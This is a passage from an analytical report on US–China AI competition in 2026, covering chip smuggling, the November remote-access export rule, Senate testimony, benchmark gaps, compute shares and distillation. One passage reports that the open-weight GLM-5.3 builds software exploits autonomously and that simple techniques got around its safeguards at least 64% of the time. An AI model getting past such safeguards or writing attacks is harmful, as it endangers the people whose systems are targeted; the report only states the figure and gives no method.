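Their stronger evidence is the average value per unit in the shipments recorded for Malaysia and Indonesia, which is $350,000 to $450,000. They write that only one type of chip costs that much, but a single Nvidia chip costs about a tenth of that, so the unit must be a server, typically with eight chips. Ordinary servers cost far less. If they cost $20,000 and AI servers cost $450,000, an average of $400,000 means that about 88% of the units are AI servers. If the shipments included a few of Nvidia's 72-chip systems, which cost millions of dollars each, a smaller share of AI units could produce the same average, but AI hardware would still make up more than 95% of the value.

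The average price rose sharply in 2026 and exceeded that of servers going to the United States. Higher memory prices could explain some of the increase, but not an average of $400,000. But the records don't identify the chips inside, and importers can declare false values. Nanos and colleagues call these public sources "infallible", which overstates the reliability of customs data.

If they are right, Chinese customs cleared many expensive AI servers in the same year that it stopped H200s and gaming cards. That is possible, because Beijing's known instructions concerned particular products, and an importer can declare a server without naming its chips. Clearing those servers would also mean that Beijing was less determined to keep American chips out than its treatment of the licensed H200 suggests.

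### How many chips make 1.5 gigawatts?

The number of chips that 1.5 gigawatts can run depends on the type of chip and on whether the figure covers only the chips, whole servers, or the entire building. An H200 draws about 700 watts and a B200 about 1,000. Nvidia's eight-chip servers draw up to 10.2 kilowatts with Hopper chips, such as the H200, and 14.3 kilowatts with Blackwell chips, such as the B200, or about 1,280 and 1,790 watts per chip. The last row of the table adds a quarter for cooling and other equipment in the building.

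| What the 1.5 gigawatts includes | If all the chips are Hopper | If all the chips are Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| The chips alone | 2.1 million | 1.5 million |
| Complete servers | 1.2 million | 840,000 |
| Complete data centers | 940,000 | 670,000 |

Companies usually describe AI projects by the power of the servers or of the whole data center, so the most plausible range is roughly 700,000 to 1.2 million chips. Together they would have a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15 to 30 billion. That is two and a half to five times the low estimate of Huawei's 2026 output, although the diverted chips arrived over several years.

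The public trade records support only part of this total. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion in suspicious shipments in 2026. At $350,000 to $450,000 for an eight-chip server, that would buy about 200,000 to 250,000 chips. Servers with that many chips would draw 250 to 450 megawatts, or between a sixth and a third of the 1.5 gigawatts. The rest depends on earlier years and on private sources that SemiAnalysis shares only with subscribers. The firm believes the largest flow is chips re-exported from the United States.

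SemiAnalysis's total is high compared with earlier work but consistent with it. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Three years at the median rate would come to 420,000 chips. SemiAnalysis's total requires a rate nearer the upper end of the range or a large increase in 2026, which the trade records seem to show.

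Criminal cases cover far fewer chips. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced a case involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, perhaps 4,000 to 5,000 chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro in a case involving about $2.5 billion of servers, which would contain roughly 50,000 chips if each server cost $400,000. Prosecutors do not allege that all of those servers reached China, but even if they all did, the two cases would account for less than a tenth of SemiAnalysis's estimate. This doesn't count heavily against the estimate, because prosecutors need proof of particular shipments and a defendant they can charge.

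### Megaspeed and the testimony on smuggling

The most prominent allegations in the fall of 2026 concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers to Chinese customers. US officials suspect it of also diverting chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Before November, a company like this could legally let a Chinese company use a server in Malaysia over the internet, but shipping that server to Shenzhen without a license would have broken American law.

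According to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), the former Megaspeed executive Alice Huang reportedly helped arrange $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and some of the chips may have gone to China. The Information reported that Jensen Huang's ties to her had enabled more than $7 billion in chip sales to China. The $7 billion could be the part of the $12 billion that went to China, or the two outlets may have counted different deals. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, $7 billion would buy about 140,000 chips. Nobody has shown how many of Megaspeed's chips left Southeast Asia.

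Jensen Huang returned as Nvidia's chief executive 11 days after resigning. US intelligence agencies have made no official finding on whether Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence, and Beijing rejects the allegation (Stepansky, 2026, *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings*). The policy question does not depend on whether she did. Senator Elizabeth Warren told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that the main questions were how Jensen Huang had spent years putting national security at risk for profit and "why our government let him do that", according to Hendrix's transcript.

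Huang told the committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." This was the first time he had acknowledged that smugglers were getting Nvidia's advanced chips into China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that he also maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls.

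Both of Huang's statements could be true. Nvidia can legally sell a chip to a server maker, which legally sells it to a company in Singapore that then smuggles it. Whether Nvidia broke the law depends largely on what it knew about its customers. Some lawmakers accused Huang of lying about sales in China, according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Republican Senator Pete Ricketts called for subpoenas of Nvidia's board members. The committee authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

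Huang's admission removes the simplest objection to SemiAnalysis's figure, that large-scale smuggling was a rumor. It does not confirm the figure, because he gave no estimate of how many chips smugglers had moved.

### Why renting was legal

US export controls developed around goods that cross borders. In January 2009, BIS said in an advisory opinion that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014. Data centers could therefore give Chinese customers access to chips that required a license to ship to China, as Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains.

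Chinese companies used this gap soon after the first controls on AI chips. The speech recognition company iFlytek could not buy Nvidia's A100 but could rent it through other companies, according to a Financial Times report cited in CSIS's *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls*. CSIS pointed out that a company with a long-term rental could train models almost as if it owned the chips.

Renting has disadvantages for the customer. The owner of the data center can see how much the customer uses, and Washington can put pressure on the owner or on the country where it operates. Neither risk applies to a smuggled chip in Beijing. But a customer that rents gets the newest chips, with working software and the manufacturer's support, and does not have to find the electricity to run them.

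Washington was considering limits on remote access to chips well before the Nvidia scandal. Members of Congress were debating them in January, and *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* (Wang, 2026) reported at the end of August that the government might extend its restrictions from shipments to remote use. The scandal probably affected the timing. In the week Huang resigned, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the department was completing the rule, which could help it answer its critics.

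### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to supply advanced AI chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data center will provide "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in one of more than 20 countries under an American arms embargo, including China (with Hong Kong), Russia and Iran. A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company is therefore covered, wherever it rents its chips. The bureau released the rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later.

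The rule sets the threshold for significant computing power at a combined TPP of 12 million. That is about 760 H200s, at about 15,800 TPP each, or about 330 B200s, at 36,000 each. The threshold applies to a single data center or to several that share their work over a network, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

That limit is low for training a leading model, but it still allows useful work. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for V3, its main model of late 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as the H200. With 760 chips, the run would take about five months. A customer could also rent 700 chips at each of ten unconnected data centers. Those chips could not exchange results quickly enough to train one large model well, but they would work well for inference, because each site can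 serve its own users.

The license requirement continues after the sale. If a data center in Malaysia buys chips for local customers and later rents more than the threshold amount to a Chinese company, the owner or operator needs a license for that change of use. This matters because a supplier may not know at the time of sale who will be renting the chips two years later.

BIS will judge these applications case by case, whereas it presumes denial for direct sales of Blackwell data center chips to China. On paper, a Chinese company could therefore have a better chance of renting a Blackwell chip in Malaysia than of buying one. How much the rule restricts Chinese companies will depend on how BIS uses this discretion.

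The rule also requires licenses for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is, because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. This requirement addresses smuggling more than renting. Under the rule, chip designers in the countries that now face a license requirement also have a harder time getting advanced chips made at foreign factories. That could help prevent a repeat of the case in which TSMC made millions of processor dies that ended up with Huawei.

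BIS warned that if countries tolerate evasion, it might restrict imports from them, add license requirements or put companies on its Entity List. The rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had never enforced.

### Exemptions and deadlines

Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States do not need the new licenses for the five countries, as long as the supplier reports the shipments. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. The exemption does not cover renting out computing power. An American cloud company can receive chips in Malaysia without a license, but it still needs one if it plans to provide more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese customer.

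The other main exemption covers commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online store or social network shows its users. BIS considers them less dangerous than advanced AI models. Large Chinese internet companies depend on such systems, so the exemption lets them keep much of their ordinary business abroad. Its limits will be hard to enforce because a customer can switch the same chips from recommending videos to training a language model, and the data center would have to monitor what its customer runs.

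A data center that provided significant computing power to covered companies before the rule has until 17 February 2027, the end of a 90-day period, to get a license, or it may face restrictions on future exports. A 30-day provision protects certain shipments that were already on their way. BIS is accepting public comments until 19 January and could change the rule in response.

The rule does not seem to cover data centers inside the United States. It requires licenses for exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and a sale by Nvidia to a data center in Texas is none of these. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies can legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. American officials could at least inspect such a data center and shut it down.

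### Reactions in the United States

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, called the rule "an important step" that would help protect America's lead in AI (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). His committee had long complained about the loophole.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the National Security Council and the Treasury Department wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's current term for AI.) A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. BIS did not explain the attribution, which may mean that the White House had lost patience with the agency or that BIS wanted others to answer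 for the rule. In either case, companies may be unsure how BIS will handle the licenses.

Lawyers for the affected companies are also worried about past rentals. Morrison Foerster writes that the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about whether earlier arrangements with Chinese customers were legal. BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of existing ones. If the agency now considers some of the old rentals illegal, data centers that relied on its 2009 and 2014 opinions could face penalties. Morrison Foerster advised companies to consider raising their concerns during the comment period.

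Suppliers reacted before the 90 days were up. According to reports collected by Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and Dell and Super Micro told customers there that they could not ship servers already on order. Data centers that had signed Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had put loans for these projects on hold. If these reports are accurate, the rule quickly reduced the supply to Chinese customers, but it also hurt local companies with no connection to China. Some of those companies may now look for other suppliers, as opponents of broad controls predict.

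On 30 November, the day before the hearings began, Nvidia announced new compliance measures. Companies that rent out its chips would have to use a tool to check who and where their users were, and Nvidia would apply the licensing rule to data centers anywhere that served China or other restricted countries. Nvidia also said it would create new compliance and security positions and support efforts in Congress to limit the types and number of chips that could go to countries of concern. Stepansky called this a pivot for Huang. The checks on users could help enforce the rule, but they depend on Nvidia, which profits from every chip it sells, and a customer can rent through a front company with paperwork that looks legitimate.

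### China's response

China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected to the rule on 17 November. Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry spokesman, called it economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that Washington was applying American law to business between other countries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry went further and said China would take countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

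These objections suggest that Beijing still wants American chips. If it were glad to see Chinese companies do without them, it would have less reason to threaten retaliation when Washington made them harder to rent. Beijing may also object to the precedent, since the same method could restrict Chinese companies' access to other technology abroad.

China does not appear to have taken any countermeasure against the rule by early December. Its threat was conditional and came only days before a summit between Xi Jinping and Trump (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*). Both governments therefore had a reason to wait. The 90-day deadline in February gives Beijing another occasion to act, because data centers without a license then risk losing future chip supplies.

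China had carried out a similar threat in June. After the Pentagon added Chinese companies to its list of firms it says support China's military, Beijing banned exports of dual-use goods to ten American companies, including the rare earth producers MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. The finance ministry also barred Chinese government agencies from buying from 46 American companies. Analysts considered the response measured, according to China Money Network's *China Counters US Export Controls on Rare Earth and Defense Firms* (2026), because it was largely symbolic but affected an industry that Washington was trying to build. Rare earths remain Beijing's strongest means of pressure, and earlier restrictions on them led the Trump administration to suspend its affiliates rule for a year.

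### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would give BIS direct authority over renting computing power. Representative Michael Lawler, a Republican, introduced it in 2025, arguing that the cloud gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the controls. The House passed it on 12 January 2026. The bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' access over the internet to any item covered by US export rules, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*.

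The November rule controls the delivery of chips to a data center and later changes in their use, but leaves BIS's old opinion on cloud computing partly in place. The bill would let BIS directly control access to the chips. That could include access to chips in US data centers, which the export rules cover even though nobody has exported them. A law would also be harder than a rule for a later administration to undo, and it would give BIS a stronger case if a company argued in court that renting is not exporting.

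The Senate had not passed the bill by early December. Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons are sponsoring the Senate version, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The bill was not among the three chip measures that congressional leaders agreed to add to the defense bill, but one of those, the AI Overwatch Act, also restricts remote access. Congress could therefore enact some limits on renting before the end of the year even if the Senate never votes on Lawler's bill.

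## How large is the US lead in AI?

In late 2026 the best American AI models on public sale were roughly three to nine months ahead of the best Chinese ones, depending on the test. Chinese developers competed mainly by charging less and letting anyone download their models. The American lead in compute was much larger, about seven to one. People could therefore reasonably call the American lead fragile or commanding, depending on whether they compared models or data centers.

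### The claims of May 2026

On 22 May, a week after Chinese customs began blocking the RTX 5090D V2, Semafor reported the ban and wrote that experts had called the American AI advantage precarious. It mentioned China's cheap energy and manufacturing capacity, and quoted an expert who had told the BBC that the Chinese model was maybe 90% as good but "10% as expensive".

The BBC's expert was Selina Xu, an analyst of Chinese technology. The BBC published her remark on 7 April, more than five weeks before the ban. Her round numbers seem more like a rough impression than a measurement.

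Semafor did not name its own experts. They may have been the business leaders whose views it reported in a newsletter just before the Trump-Xi summit, under the headline "Business leaders see US AI advantage". If so, they thought the United States was ahead and doubted only how secure its lead was, and they spoke before the ban. Or they may have been the experts and politicians whom Semafor asked to assess the summit afterward.

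Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent claimed at the summit that the United States had a commanding lead. He had reasons to say so, since the administration was negotiating with Beijing and had approved sales of Nvidia's H200, which are easier to defend if the lead is large. AI received little attention in the talks. CSIS noted that the Chinese government afterward announced a US-China dialogue on AI, without giving a date, and that Washington had made no similar statement.

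### How many months behind?

Most measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service or its partners. This roughly compares the two countries because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and the strongest closed models are American. The comparison would understate China's position if a Chinese company kept a better model closed.

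*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models using an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. For each open-weight model, it finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level around 1 September, 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November and 93 days before Raschka's calculation on 3 December.

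The lag depends partly on the date of measurement, because it grows each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. It also depends on what counts as a release. Customers could use K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's own service from 23 October, only 52 days after Fable 5.1 reached the same score.

Other researchers have tested different abilities. *Open-weight models*, by the American research group Epoch AI, collects several of the group's estimates. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers hacking. The table lists their results alongside Raschka's.

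| Ability tested | Date of the estimate | How far open-weight models were behind |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch's index) | October 2025 | about 3 months |
| General ability (Epoch's index) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking (AISI's tests) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly (Epoch's test) | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Hacking (Epoch's index) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
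| General ability (Artificial Analysis index) | 3 December 2026 | about 3 months |

These figures do not show a clear trend. Epoch's estimate of the gap in general ability rose from 3 months to 4, but AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed from a range of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

Commentators who compare the countries directly often give larger numbers. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, put the American labs six to nine months ahead in November 2026. Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall nine months behind.

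### Why the estimates differ

Models can score higher on tests whose questions are public, because developers may choose training data that resembles the questions or include the questions by accident. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 standard tests and found that open models were about four to six months behind on the public tests but eight to ten months behind on the private ones. If Chinese labs tune their models more heavily for well-known tests than US labs do, an index built from those tests will understate the US lead.

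Old tests can also make a gap appear to close. Once the best models solve nearly every problem in a test, a weaker model can catch up in score without becoming as capable. The best score on Epoch's furniture test rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, so the test will soon be too easy to distinguish the leading models. SemiAnalysis therefore judged models from different years by different sets of benchmarks.

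Hacking is a special case because a developer may not want its model to be good at it. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot measured K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks on software and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. The model's hacking score is therefore a poor guide to Moonshot's technical level. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) explains that Epoch instead based its estimate of six to seven months on GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, the best open-weight model on Epoch's hacking index.

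A lag in days also measures only how long ago American models reached the score that Chinese models have now, not how long Chinese labs will need to reach today's American score. Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro did not change when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, although the new model scored 368, 31 points higher than Kimi.

The gap in scores did widen. On a separate index from Artificial Analysis, K3.1 Pro scored 55 in October, three points behind the leader, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). By early December it trailed the top closed models by 11 or 12 points, according to *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026). Revisions to the index could explain some of that change, but new American models probably account for most of it.

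The November jump on Epoch AI's index was equal to roughly two and a half months of progress. Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Since January, the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of eight points, or four months, according to Epoch AI, which works out to about two points a month.

### What unreleased models do to the figures

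All of these comparisons depend on models that outsiders can test. Suppose an American lab finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a Chinese lab finishes an equally good model in June and releases it in July. The releases are three months apart, but the American lab had the ability five months earlier. Withholding models hides part of the American lead only if American labs wait longer than Chinese ones, and nobody outside the companies knows how long each waits.

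Claude Mythos Preview, the hacking-capable model that Anthropic withheld from the public in April, is the best-documented example. Raschka excludes it because he counts only publicly available models. In late September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that Zhipu's model could also build complete attacks without human help. The Chinese model therefore trailed Mythos Preview by at most about five months, plus however long Anthropic had its model before announcing it. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but Epoch's experiments support their finding. GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

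A lead of this size may therefore help defenders less than it appears to. Anthropic's limited release helped them find more than 10,000 flaws before similar models spread. But GLM-5.3 arrived within six months, and in Anthropic's tests, simple techniques got around its safeguards at least 64% of the time.

### Kimi K3 and its successor

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 17 July 2026 and promised to release its weights ten days later. By Raschka's measure, it was 95 days behind the closed models when the weights came out. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that there was alarm in Silicon Valley and that analysts thought the model could narrow the gap to weeks.

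Demand was so high that Moonshot ran short of computing power. It stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after the launch, according to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026). Moonshot was working toward a stock market listing, which gave it a strong reason to sign up as many subscribers as it could. An American company with a popular product might have run short too, but the episode fits what Chinese labs say about their lack of chips. It also shows that a lab can have enough compute to train a strong model but not enough to serve everyone who wants it.

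Releasing the weights reduces this problem, because other companies can run the model on their own chips. Krywko suggests that this could help Moonshot compete well beyond its own data centers. Dean Ball, who heads strategic work at OpenAI, warned of "full AI communism" if open-weight models came to dominate. OpenAI, which sells access to closed models, would lose business if that happened.

No reliable account of the chips used to train K3 seems to have been published by early December. The H200s that Beijing let in during the summer are very unlikely to have played a large part, because very few had arrived by the time Moonshot unveiled the finished model. Most Chinese companies still relied on Nvidia for training at the time, so Moonshot probably used older Nvidia chips or rented ones, but it could have used Chinese chips for some of the work.

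K3.1 Pro followed on 23 October. Moonshot built it on K3 and mainly changed the post-training, the later stage in which a developer teaches a base model to follow instructions and solve problems. The company used much more computing power for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever leads to good results. Artificial Analysis scored K3.1 Pro above Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and below only Claude Opus 5.5. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports allegations about paid influencers around the launch, so Artificial Analysis's score is better evidence than the praise online.

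### Shares of the world's compute

Using Epoch's data on chip imports, Bogaart and colleagues report that the United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10%. The US share of new capacity reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026).

China has about 18% of AI chips by number, a larger share than it has by performance. The two shares imply that the average AI chip in China has about half the performance of the average chip elsewhere. Chinese buyers depend more on weaker chips, partly because US rules bar them from buying the best ones.

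Epoch tracks the chips mainly through customs records, which works because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through packaging plants in Taiwan. These records can miss Huawei processors made in China, and can show a smuggled chip as being in Malaysia when it is in China. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. Chinese labs can therefore probably use somewhat more than 10% of the world's AI compute, though Huawei's output is too small to raise that share much.

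Other estimates are similar. Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times as much compute as China. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), published by the research organization Forethought, puts the ratio at nine to one.

American companies are also spending much more. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Congress in April that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each. That average is about nine times Alibaba's yearly figure, though not all of the American companies' spending goes to AI.

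Parrack considers this advantage more important than a few months of research. A lab with more compute can run more experiments at once, and as AI models take over more of the research, adding chips becomes similar to adding researchers. More compute also lets a country run more AI workers across its economy and, if necessary, its military. On this view, two countries with equally good models would still have very different amounts of AI labor.

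Parrack also considers the objection that China could pool its chips while American companies keep theirs separate. If five American companies divided the 72% equally, each would have about 14% of the world total, against 10% for a single Chinese project. The lead would shrink from 7:1 to less than 1.5:1. But pooling would be hard, because China's chips are of many kinds and belong to companies that need them for their own customers.

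### Ninety percent as good at a tenth of the price

A cheaper model can be the better purchase even if it fails more often. Suppose that model A solves 80% of tasks and costs $1.00 per task, while model B solves 72% and costs $0.10. B is then 90% as good as A at 10% of the price, as in Xu's remark. If somebody has to repair each failure at a cost of *F* dollars, the average cost per task is

A: 1.00 + 0.20*F*

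B: 0.10 + 0.28*F*

B saves $0.90 per task but fails on eight more tasks in every hundred. It is cheaper overall if a failure costs less than $11.25 to repair ($0.90 / 0.08).

| Cost of repairing a failure | Average cost with A | Average cost with B |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $1.20 | $0.38 |
| $5.00 | $2.00 | $1.50 |
| $11.25 | $3.25 | $3.25 |
| $50.00 | $11.00 | $14.10 |

An online store that sorts customer reviews should choose B because a wrong label costs it almost nothing, while a bank that must pay a programmer for an hour to fix each mistake should choose A.

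Many companies can do better by using both A and B. If a failure is easy to detect, as when a program does not pass its tests, a company can give every task to B first and send A only the 28% that B fails. This costs $0.10 + 0.28 × $1.00 = $0.38 per task before repairs. If A can solve everything that B can, the company gets the same 80% success rate as with A alone, for 38% of the price.

Long tasks favor the stronger model because errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 50-step task without an error about 61% of the time. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time does so about 36% of the time. A small difference on short test questions can therefore become a large one when a model works for hours on its own.

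The tenfold price difference does not hold for the best Chinese model, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro. Moonshot charges $2 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $10 per million tokens the model produces. Willison points out that this is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 and the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. If B cost $0.50 per task instead of $0.10, a company should switch to A once a failure costs more than $6.25 to repair.

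Other Chinese models remain much cheaper. A report from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, found Chinese open-weight models drastically cheaper to use and about four months behind (Tom's Hardware, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). Any company with suitable chips can offer an open-weight model, so competition keeps its price close to the cost of running it.

### Who uses Chinese models?

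Chinese developers look more successful when measured by tokens used than by sales. If a Chinese model costs a tenth as much per token as an American one, customers have to use ten times as many tokens to bring in the same revenue. Wang writes that American labs can earn far more, which helps them pay for chips and attract researchers, including many from China.

The AI newsletter Interconnects describes a market split like the one in the example above. The best closed models keep making new and more valuable kinds of work possible, and many customers pay extra for them. Once an open model can do a task, the cost of that task falls sharply. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will take a growing share of repetitive work, while closed labs may gain an advantage by training directly on their users' feedback.

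Chinese developers' position in this market is partly a choice. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that limits on the industry and Beijing's priorities have led them to compete on measures other than having the strongest model. A lab with few chips has good reason to concentrate on cheap models that other people can run.

American chips help Chinese AI models spread. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) argues that American leadership in chips and cloud services gives these models a platform. This complicates Jensen Huang's argument that the world should build AI on American technology. Nvidia profits when a data center abroad runs Kimi on its chips, but an American model developer may lose a customer.

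### How can the model gap be so much smaller than the compute gap?

If only computing power mattered, a Chinese lab with a seventh of its competitor's compute would be about 16 months behind. This uses the same calculation as for Mythos, with the compute used in leading training runs growing about 4.2-fold a year. The measured gap is much smaller. To be only four months behind, the lab would have to get about 4.3 times as much out of each unit of compute as its competitor does, and to be seven months behind, three times as much.

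Part of the explanation is that a lab does not need all of its country's chips to train one model. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls can affect an entire AI industry more easily than a single training run. DeepSeek's V3 run, at 2.8 million chip-hours, would have occupied 2,000 chips for about two months. American companies have far more chips, but they divide them among several competing labs and use many to serve customers. The gap between the largest Chinese and American training runs can therefore be smaller than the gap between the two countries' total chip supplies.

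Chinese labs also save compute in several ways. One is to build a "mixture of experts", a model made of many parts, of which only a few work on each token. K3 and DeepSeek's V3 are both models of this kind. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so it does about one-eighteenth as much arithmetic as a model of the same size that uses all of them. The real saving is smaller, because a conventional model could match V3's quality with fewer than 671 billion parameters.

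DeepSeek also did much of V3's training with 8-bit floating-point numbers (numbers whose decimal point can move) instead of 16-bit ones. The 8-bit numbers take half the memory, and Nvidia's Hopper chips can process them about twice as fast. Huawei's Ascend 910C can process 8-bit whole numbers quickly but does not directly support 8-bit floating-point numbers, so a lab that moves this kind of training to that chip loses some of the benefit.

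Reusing a base model also saves compute. K3.1 Pro improved on K3 without a new base. Developers also train smaller models on more data. Epoch found that recent open models had about 20 times as much training data per active parameter as an influential 2022 study recommended for making the best use of training compute. This approach takes extra compute during training, but the model then needs less each time someone uses it, which helps a lab short of chips for inference.

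American labs can also use all of these methods. Amazon's Ergo is a mixture of experts too, and Chinese labs have published many of their techniques. Efficiency can explain the small gap only to the extent that Chinese labs are more efficient than American ones. Scarcity gives them a reason to be, but a lasting three- or fourfold advantage is hard to believe when competitors can read about the methods.

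### Accusations of distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. A lab sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This saves the lab some of the work of finding out how to solve the problems, because the answers already show one way that works. Many labs distill their own models. American critics complain that Chinese labs distill their competitors' models without permission.

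OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Both American companies compete with the labs they accused. They can see activity on their own servers, but not how much their models' answers improved the Chinese models.

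The reported amount of distillation is too small to replace ordinary training. If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion, about 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to train V3. But post-training needs far less data, and good examples of how to write software or use tools can make a large difference there. Distillation could therefore explain how a Chinese lab with a strong base model closes the last few months of the gap, but not how the lab got the base model.

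Copying also has a limit, because a lab that learns from only one model will rarely surpass it in all areas. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro scored slightly higher than Claude Fable 5.1 on one of the Artificial Analysis indexes. Moonshot could have learned from several models, but the result is easier to explain if its own reinforcement learning also contributed. Labs also can't distill a model that its developer keeps private, which gives American labs another reason to delay releases.

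Ahmed lists a crackdown on distillation and the export controls among the reasons Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. If the gap grows over the next few months, it will be hard to tell which of the two was responsible, because Washington restricted chip rentals in the same month as the crackdown.

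## Do cheap energy and manufacturing capacity favor China?

China's cheap energy and manufacturing capacity, which Semafor mentioned in its report on the May ban, gave it less of an advantage in AI in 2026 than their size suggests. Chinese companies had far more electricity than their advanced chips could use. Some American companies had the opposite problem and waited years for a grid connection. China's factories lead the world in batteries, magnets and many robot parts, but not in the processors that train and run AI models.

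### Electricity in the two countries

China had 4,160 gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity at the end of October 2026, about 410 GW (10.9%) more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量达41.6亿千瓦* (2026). In 2025 it added 543 GW, including 311 GW of solar and 119 GW of wind, according to Mercom India's *China Installed 1.2 TW of Solar, 650 GW of Wind Capacity*. The United States added 53 GW that year. Developers there planned a record 86 GW for 2026, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026).

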